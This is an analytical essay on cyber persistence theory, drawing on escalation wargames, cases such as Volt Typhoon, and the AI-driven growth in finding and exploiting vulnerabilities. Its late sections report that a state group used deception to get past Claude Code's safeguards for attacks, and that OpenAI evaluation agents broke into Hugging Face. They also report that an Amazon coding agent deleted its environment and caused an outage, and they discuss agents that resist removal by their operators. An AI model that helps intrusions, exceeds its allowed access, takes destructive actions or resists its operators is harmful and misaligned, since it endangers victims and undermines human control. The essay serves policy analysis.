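Officials in wargames also held back, but because they thought cyber attacks highly provocative, whereas the public in the survey seemed to find them less provocative than bombs. Schneider analysed six crisis games held at the Naval War College from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. Fischerkeller (2022) reports in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* that in five of the games, players launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional attacks, and some feared that going earlier could "lead to nuclear war". Restraint therefore depends on the attacker fearing escalation, as these officials did, or the victim finding cyber attacks less provocative, as the public seemed to.

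Jensen and Valeriano reported a larger simulation in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). About 3,000 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel advised one of two invented nuclear-armed rivals in a territorial dispute. The researchers randomly varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents had cyber responses available. Only about one in ten respondents chose to escalate: 9.9% of Americans, 15.8% of Russians and 5.5% of Israelis. An earlier survey of 800 people, described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), found similar reluctance, with 52% choosing to de-escalate and 18% preferring to escalate.

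Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations offer a way out of a crisis, but their data support a weaker claim. Outside Russia, neither the cyber incident nor the availability of cyber options made much difference to whether people wanted to escalate. The best evidence for their conclusion is that Americans without cyber options chose a military show of force 110 times, while a group of about the same size with cyber options chose it 66 times. Something similar happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone and the United States responded with a cyber operation instead of air strikes.

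Fischerkeller objects that respondents chose their general posture before they saw any options, and that the researchers decided which options counted as de-escalatory. The simulation therefore shows which options people who already want to de-escalate will pick, but not how the other side would interpret those choices. In *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures*, Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) again argue, this time using an experimental wargame, that cyber options can ease a crisis.

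Other recent work is less comforting. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players in which cyber weapons threatened nuclear command systems. Players who trusted their own cyber exploits planned more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. This overconfidence was a greater danger than fear of being hacked, which did not drive players to use nuclear weapons first. In a survey experiment by Lauren Sukin, Americans preferred cyber attacks to attacks with every other kind of weapon, even when casualties and effectiveness were held constant. Leaders may use cyber attacks often because the public favours them.

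Lonergan and Lonergan's *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, the fullest set of case studies, examines American dealings with major rivals and the role of cyber operations in several international crises. They argue that these operations seldom escalate because they are secret, do limited damage and are often worth more as sources of intelligence. A leader who wants a dramatic cyber strike during a crisis will usually find that nobody has the right access ready. This is a rival explanation for the whole record, and it requires no agreement between states. If they are right, restraint comes largely from technical difficulty and could weaken as operations become quicker and more destructive.

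Case studies, unlike surveys, can trace how a decision was made, but they depend on what governments have made public. They also can't cover events that haven't happened. As Fischerkeller points out, there is no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and none of the disputes in the rivalry dataset included any crisis.

### Healey and Snyder's objection

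Healey and Snyder mainly criticize the prediction. They say a stable system corrects itself, as a thermostat does. Empires stop expanding when distance makes further conquest cost more than it brings in, and arms races slow when a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack. They find no such mechanism in cyberspace. The calm so far may reflect eight decades without a war between great powers, in which case it will fade as relations worsen.

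That leaves bargaining through action, and they doubt that the rivals can read one another well enough. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of answering each move in kind, works when both sides can tell cooperation from cheating. According to US intelligence, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal looked to him like American operations. Washington saw the interference as an outrage and stepped up its own response. US departments can also respond differently to the same act. Cyber Command might let a Chinese intrusion pass as normal espionage while the Justice Department indicts the people behind it, and Beijing has to guess which response reflects the American rule.

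Healey and Snyder also distinguish balanced competition from competition for dominance. In balanced competition, each side wants to do well but does not seek supremacy, and ordinary prudence may be enough to keep the peace. In a competition for dominance, the losing side faces lasting subordination, so it has reason to take risks before giving in. Rules then matter more and are harder to agree on. Britain forced France to back down over Fashoda in 1898 without a war, but the great-power crises that began in 1905 ended in war in 1914.

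The older papers on persistence theory already contain much of the reply. They never required the two sides to hold the same rules, and Fischerkeller and Harknett expected conventions to develop through both contact and diplomacy. The papers also argued that persistent engagement is somewhat stabilising, because it stops rivals from accumulating gains and so removes the power shifts that would tempt a loser to fight. They dismissed escalation dominance in cyberspace as unsustainable, so the warning about dominance counts more against Washington's recent language than against the theory. The point about misreading is harder to answer. Both sides learn the limits from repeated contact only if each understands what the other's moves mean, and the 2016 case suggests that they can just as easily learn the wrong thing.

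### What eight years of activity have produced

Healey and Snyder argue that success should appear as fewer or milder attacks by states, and after eight years they see no obvious fall in the number or severity of attacks. The theory's proponents can reply that their goal was to deny rivals strategic gains, whatever the number of attacks, and that nobody knows how bad things would have been without persistent engagement. These are reasonable points about the theory, but Cyber Command promised more, and it is fair to hold it to that. By Fischerkeller and Harknett's own account, the command expected its approach to push many adversaries to move resources to defence and reduce their attacks.

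Cyber Command's public mission count does not show whether competition in cyberspace stays below armed conflict. General Joshua Rudd, the command's new head, told a House committee in April 2026 that it had carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25% more than in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). That is consistent with Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says*, which quotes Rudd's predecessor as counting over 6,000 "successful operations" in 2024. But Rudd did not explain what counted as a mission or how many had succeeded, and he left the total out of his written statement for the Senate a week later. That statement, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), reports more than two dozen hunt-forward missions in 2025. If the command counts missions the same way in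 both figures, hunt-forward missions, the kind outsiders understand best, made up well under 1% of the total.

A count of missions measures only effort, so a fairer test would be to name the gain that each campaign was meant to deny a particular rival, and then ask whether the rival got it anyway, or got it later and with more difficulty. The answer would probably differ by rival. In *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, Ferren, who helped write the 2023 national cybersecurity strategy, credits persistent engagement with successes against Islamic State propaganda, Russian election interference and ransomware gangs. But Ferren expects the approach to fail against China, because American operators struggle to get access there and contractors can replace lost infrastructure faster than anyone can disrupt it.

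The prediction about stability needs another test, which is whether rivals give up particular kinds of operation once the United States contests them. The early signs are poor. American activity has grown quickly, yet New Kerala's *US Cyber and Special Ops Now Central to Modern Warfare* quotes Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, describing a "strategic shift from exploitation to effects" among adversaries. That doesn't prove that American activity caused the shift, but the theory predicted that the limits would become clearer, and rivals seem to be testing them instead.

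### Volt Typhoon

Sutton's example was Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers inside American infrastructure. In early 2024 the United States and its closest intelligence partners warned that the group was positioning itself to disrupt or destroy essential services in a future crisis or war. Lonergan and Poznansky (2025), in *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, contrast it with Salt Typhoon, which broke into American telephone companies to spy. Salt Typhoon's access provides intelligence as soon as its operators can listen, while Volt Typhoon's is valuable mainly for what China could do with it later.

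Volt Typhoon counts as agreed competition by the theory's own test, because it has damaged nothing. In 2022, Fischerkeller advised the Pentagon to campaign continuously in peacetime to set the conditions for success before a crisis or war, and China appears to be doing exactly that. The United States does it too. Healey and Snyder describe parts of the US military gaining access to critical Chinese infrastructure to prepare for war, and the New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had planted malware in Russia's power grid.

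The case is consistent with the claim that competition stays below armed conflict, but it is much harder to reconcile with the prediction. Washington has tried to draw a red line around pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure, and as Ferren notes, the line has not held. Perhaps the two sides are converging on a norm that allows such pre-positioning, but then tacit bargaining has produced a rule that American officials call intolerable.

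It also makes a crisis more dangerous. Buchanan and Cunningham describe how a state that finds an intruder in its systems during a confrontation may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack, and may decide to strike first. An intrusion that was harmless in peacetime could then help start the fighting. Precedent is somewhat reassuring. Lonergan and Poznansky recall that the US government accused Russia in 2018 of penetrating American energy, water and aviation systems, and Moscow does not appear to have used that access for attacks, even after invading Ukraine in 2022.

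### Venezuela and Iran

In early 2026, American cyber forces took part in armed attacks. During Operation Absolute Resolve, the raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, Cyber Command reportedly helped "create a pathway" for special forces, and President Trump said the United States had blacked out much of Caracas. The command then supported Operation Epic Fury, the war against Iran. Nextgov reported that Rudd told Congress both operations were prime examples of cyber forces working as part of the wider military.

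Neither operation contradicts the record that cyber activity has not led to war. There is no sign that hacking drew the United States into either conflict. Leaders decided to use force, and cyber units helped them do it. The cases also arguably fall outside the theory's scope. Fischerkeller wrote in 2022 that the incentives behind agreed competition do not hold in a military crisis, where states are already coercing each other and have exceeded the limit on force.

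This is a consistent position, and Fischerkeller took it four years before the raid on Caracas. But if an operation leaves agreed competition the moment it contributes to an armed attack, then agreed competition stays below armed conflict partly by definition, which makes the headline claim less impressive. Whether the competition itself pushes states into armed conflict can still be tested, but these two cases provide little evidence. Venezuela and Iran were also far weaker than the United States, so the outcome doesn't show how a confrontation with China would go. Iran did retaliate online, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that hackers aligned with Tehran had compromised critical infrastructure in the United States.

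The operations may matter more for what other governments learn from them. Ferren stresses that a cyber strike takes painstaking intelligence work against a specific target, usually with a foothold in place beforehand. Any government that saw the blackout in Caracas now has reason to treat an American intrusion into its power grid as the first stage of an attack, even when the intrusion is only meant to gather intelligence.

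## Which premises AI strengthens and which it weakens

Cyber persistence theory was developed when people found the vulnerabilities and ran the operations, but AI systems now do much of both. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett's second book, *Cyber Persistence and Campaigning* (2026), argues that continuous cyber campaigns help states avoid unwanted crises, or prevail if one comes. The publisher's description does not mention AI. Other writers have begun to connect AI with the theory, but AI's effect on each premise still largely has to be inferred.

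### The supply of vulnerabilities

AI most clearly supports the premise that networks always contain exploitable weaknesses. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, in work by Google's Project Zero. For most of 2025, reported finds were in the single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500.

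On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them) in every major operating system and web browser. It also chained several flaws into single attacks. Anthropic withheld the model from general release (Csernatoni and Pawlak, *When AI Agents Attack*, 2026). Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish without human help.

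CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that Mythos changes less than claimed, because deployed software already contained thousands of vulnerabilities and the leading signals intelligence agencies have probably had similar capabilities for years. On this view, Mythos mainly makes it easier to find and exploit flaws. This is a fair correction to talk of a revolution, but it supports cyber persistence theory, which never depended on vulnerabilities being new. If the best agencies could already find plenty of them, many others now can too.

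Speed may matter more than numbers. Healey (2026) reports in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first confirmed attack using it has fallen from about ten months five years ago to three hours now. Organisations still take 243 days on average to patch.

A system is exposed from the time attackers start using a flaw until its owner patches it. Exposure is the patching time minus the exploitation gap, or zero if the patch comes first. When the gap was ten months, or about 304 days, an organisation that patched on day 243 had 61 days to spare. With the same patching time, it is now exposed for almost all of those 243 days.

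Subtracting one average from another makes the past look too safe, however. Organisations that patched late were exposed even then, and the spare days of the prompt ones did nothing to protect them. Suppose half of all organisations patch after 30 days and half after 456, which still averages 243:

| Patching time | Exposure with a ten-month gap | Exposure with a three-hour gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None | About 30 days |
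| 456 days | 152 days | About 456 days |
| Average of the two | 76 days | About 243 days |

In this invented example, exposure roughly triples instead of rising from nothing. Healey does not explain which vulnerabilities or organisations the figures cover, and the patching average may be based on different flaws from the exploitation gap. The first confirmed attack also hits just one victim, and others may have weeks before anyone tries the flaw on them. Many flaws are never exploited. The figures are good evidence that the time to react has shrunk, but they don't measure how long a typical organisation is in danger.

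By this simple measure, an organisation that cut its patching time from 243 days to 100 gained nothing when attackers took ten months to exploit a vulnerability. If they take three hours, the same cut would remove 143 days of exposure. This strengthens the part of initiative persistence that concerns closing one's own vulnerabilities.

Healey expects the near future to resemble the early 2000s, when worms spread through flaws that nearly all computers shared. One worm, SQL Slammer, scanned more than 90% of the internet within ten minutes of its release in January 2003. By one estimate, such worms cost over $250 billion between 1999 and 2004. Yet Healey notes that military and intelligence forces had no meaningful constant contact in those years. This fits poorly with the theory, which derives constant contest from connected networks and abundant vulnerabilities, because the early internet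 had both. States had fewer trained hackers then, and there was less to steal, so abundant flaws may be necessary for constant contest but not enough to cause it.

### Could AI repair use up the vulnerabilities?

The opposite outcome is also possible. Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber coordinator, compares the coming wave of AI-found flaws to a cleansing forest fire that burns off old software. Healey describes the hopeful outcome as a new ecosystem in which defenders have found and patched every vulnerability. The premise would then be false, and states could rely on well-built systems for security.

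Governments have started to pursue this. On 14 July 2026 the Trump administration announced Gold Eagle, a joint effort with industry to find and fix vulnerabilities, as FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026) reports. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges companies to harden their systems within months and the executive branch to help set patching priorities. Microsoft set a precedent after the worms of the early 2000s, when it stopped developing new Windows features for two months while it retrained 8,500 employees to write safer code, and system-wide vulnerability fell.

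But fixing a flaw is harder than finding it, because someone has to check that the patch won't break anything and then persuade thousands of owners to install it. Healey expects AI defence to benefit mainly the best-funded organisations and the customers of large platforms. Industrial control systems, hospital equipment, satellites and home routers mostly fall outside that protection, and a hostile state would want to reach several of these.

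Even if AI fixed every software flaw, vulnerabilities as the theorists define them would remain, because they include careless procedures and employees who can be fooled. After Microsoft's clean-up, attackers came to rely more on deception, and Healey thinks they may do so again. A contest that relied mostly on deception would look much more like ordinary spying, and so more like the intelligence contest that Rovner and Lindsay describe. AI repair could therefore weaken the case for a separate theory of cyberspace without ending hacking.

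### Persistence with fewer people

Continuous operations need a steady supply of skilled operators, which the theory's structural argument largely assumes. Russia ran short within weeks of invading Ukraine in 2022. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment showing that Russian operations quickly became cruder as the initial technical resources ran out.

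In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that suggested a way around the shortage. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used deception to get past the safeguards in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used the tool against about 30 organisations. AI carried out 80–90% of the work. If labour had been the only constraint, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, since people presumably still made the hardest decisions. By using an American company's product, the group also risked being discovered by that company.

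Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have proposed a threshold for the next stage: a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" that could, at a minimum, carry out by itself an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and costs at least a million dollars. Their example of an operation on that scale is the theft of files from the US Office of Personnel Management. Such an agent could also leave small AI models inside a victim's network to read files and send back only the valuable ones, making the intruder harder to notice because less data moves. The researchers thought these systems could be feasible before the end of the decade, which looks cautious after the results of 2026.

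The US government wants the same advantage. The White House promised in its March 2026 strategy to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both network defence and disruption. Cyber Command had asked for only $5 million for its AI programme in fiscal 2026, out of a Pentagon cyber research budget of $1.3 billion, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Inside Cybercom's AI Playbook*. Its request later rose to $138 million. Army Cyber Command is also adopting agents. A budget request shows little beyond ambition, but agents clearly appeal to a command whose civilian overseer says that demand far exceeds supply.

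AI thus makes the theory's advice easier for everyone to follow, and a state with few hackers may gain more than China, which already has many. Cost may also put defenders at a disadvantage. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, points out that the strongest AI systems need a lot of computing power. A defender may be unable to afford to use them to protect every system it owns, while an attacker can use them against only a few.

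Automation also strengthens the premise that successful defence does not wear attackers down, because an agent that fails can easily try again, and can rebuild its control servers or change how it communicates when someone disrupts them. But it weakens the policy built on that premise, since much of defend forward consists of disrupting infrastructure that the adversary then has to replace. If replacing it takes almost no money or effort, Cyber Command would have to go after something scarcer, such as the attacker's access to computing power or capable models.

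### Restraint when agents make the decisions

Agreed competition depends on people judging how far to go. According to Just Security, serious escalation is rare partly because human operators calibrate operations and can pause or abort them. But an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before an official reviews any of them.

Leaders would still have more than minutes to decide on war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) distinguishes tactical action, which moves at network speed, from operational and strategic action, which is slower. A president can still take a week to decide how to respond, but far more may have happened by the time the president hears of it. Healey and Snyder note that rivals have few other channels for warning each other that an exchange is getting out of proportion.

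Tacit bargaining depends on each side interpreting the other's moves, and agents could also make that harder. When Cyber Command disconnected the Internet Research Agency, Moscow could assume that someone in Washington had chosen the target and the timing. If an agent picks its own route through a power company's network to reach a ministry, the government there may conclude that the other side is preparing a blackout, even though nobody ordered one. This uncertainty might occasionally help, because a government that wants to avoid a fight can accept the explanation that a machine made a mistake.

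Machines do make such mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an account that August by the independent evaluator METR. At Amazon, an AI coding agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in as the best way to complete a task. Part of Amazon's cloud service went down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times story cited by Axios. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, told Axios that people should keep reviewing what agents do, so that defenders know who was responsible for a decision and why. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), a research agenda from the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, calls the underlying problem a "control deficit".

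Military agents would make this harder, because an agent built to survive inside a hostile network has to resist removal, and the same abilities could help it resist its own operators. Analysts writing in Just Security about the programme that lets private firms carry out cyber operations add that rogue agents might interfere with other American operations or provoke a military confrontation.

The most serious case involves nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, in a 2026 interview on the podcast *Horns of a Dilemma*, distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental paths from cyber operations to nuclear escalation. Agents seem most likely to raise the risk of inadvertent and accidental escalation, for instance by spreading into a system that shares a network with nuclear command. Dubber and Lazar go further in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*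 (2025), arguing that autonomous cyber weapons create a credible path to catastrophe. The researchers who defined highly autonomous agents consider nuclear escalation improbable but serious enough to plan for. They want governments to promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems, and senior officials to approve each high-risk operation.

There is a good argument that these fears overstate what the technology can do. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that automation lets attackers work faster but makes them more likely to be caught or to have something go wrong. This applies Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control to automation. If the trade-off holds, AI will do little for operations that need stealth, and defenders may gain more from its ability to spot patterns. Healey agrees about the most sensitive targets, where an intruder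 must stay hidden for months while determined defenders look for it.

Evidence from actual intrusions partly supports this. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, a study for the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. But this limitation may not last. TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Chinese hackers were using slow, quiet AI attacks to avoid detection, though most AI attacks were still noisy.

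The argument from stealth also applies only to deliberate strikes. It gives a reason to doubt that AI will soon let a state mount a precise strike on a well-guarded target. It gives no reason to worry less about accidents, because an agent that is fast, clumsy and easy to catch is the kind that might cause an incident nobody intended.

### Criminals and AI companies

Tacit bargaining also assumes that the players are states, which can recognise each other's limits and have something to lose by crossing them. Criminal gangs have always been present in cyberspace, but they rarely matched the skill of a good intelligence service, and AI narrows that gap. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sees a "marked" increase in fast, cheap AI-assisted attacks. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses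 on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) reports that the FBI began a 90-day campaign to help organisations withstand rapid intrusions that use AI tools such as ARTEX. Healey mentions the first documented ransomware attack in which an AI agent ran the entire extortion.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the spread hard to reverse. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts, and Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its service. Nobody can do this once a gang runs the model on its own computers. More capable criminals would also make attacks harder to attribute, because investigators could no longer treat sophistication as a sign that a government was responsible. A state might then retaliate against a rival for a gang's attack.

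The theory can accommodate some of this. Fischerkeller and Harknett already ask companies and civilian agencies to practise initiative persistence, and that advice is more urgent when there are many capable criminals. But the theory doesn't explain why actors who have no territory to defend and don't fear an air strike would show restraint.

AI companies pose a different problem because they can decide who holds the initiative. By choosing which organisations got Mythos Preview first, Anthropic also chose whose software would be repaired first. Healey expects most countries to rely on a few American and Chinese firms for their cyber defence, which would hurt them whenever relations worsened. These countries could follow the theory's advice only if a foreign supplier allowed it.

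Governments have not given up control, though. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and a federal order briefly shut down two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company decides who may use its model unless its government overrules it. The premise that states are the main actors holds fairly well for the United States and China, which have the leading firms and the power to command them, but it is much weaker for other countries.

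### Could AI end competition below armed conflict?

If AI made cyberattacks as destructive as bombs, the distinction between hacking and armed attack might disappear, along with the space in which the theory says states compete. Sulmeyer (2026), formerly the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that this has not happened so far because attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work through complex classification rules, and assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale.

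AI clearly eases the shortage of experts. It may help attackers predict an attack's effects if an agent can map the target in detail, but a power grid is connected to factories, hospitals and pumps that no intruder has mapped, and an unsupervised agent adds uncertainty. Governments set the classification rules. Of these three obstacles, AI has reduced the shortage of experts the most, which makes large attacks more likely but not reliable.

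Even a dependable cyberweapon wouldn't end the competition by itself. States have had missiles for as long as the internet has existed, and they have kept hacking each other without firing them. The threat of retaliation that discourages air raids would apply equally to a cyberattack that killed as many people. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett's second book treats cyber operations as preparation for a possible conflict, not as substitutes for conventional or nuclear arms. They would have to revise that judgement if such a weapon existed, but they could keep their account of everyday exploitation.

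A narrower version of the argument is more troubling. If AI shortens the time between gaining access and attacking, more ordinary intrusions will look like the start of a war, and governments will find them harder to tolerate. For example, if an agent that broke into a power company to copy documents could black out a region within an hour of a new instruction, such espionage would cause as much alarm as Volt Typhoon, whose operators had to prepare their positions in advance.

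Healey and Snyder suggest that AI makes a cyber version of mutually assured destruction "slightly more plausible". With nuclear weapons, each side held back because the other could survive a first strike and retaliate. Cyber weapons are poorly suited to that role because a single update can remove the flaw an attack depends on, while a missile on a submarine stays useful for decades. Faster repair by AI would also give a state more reason to use its access before losing it.
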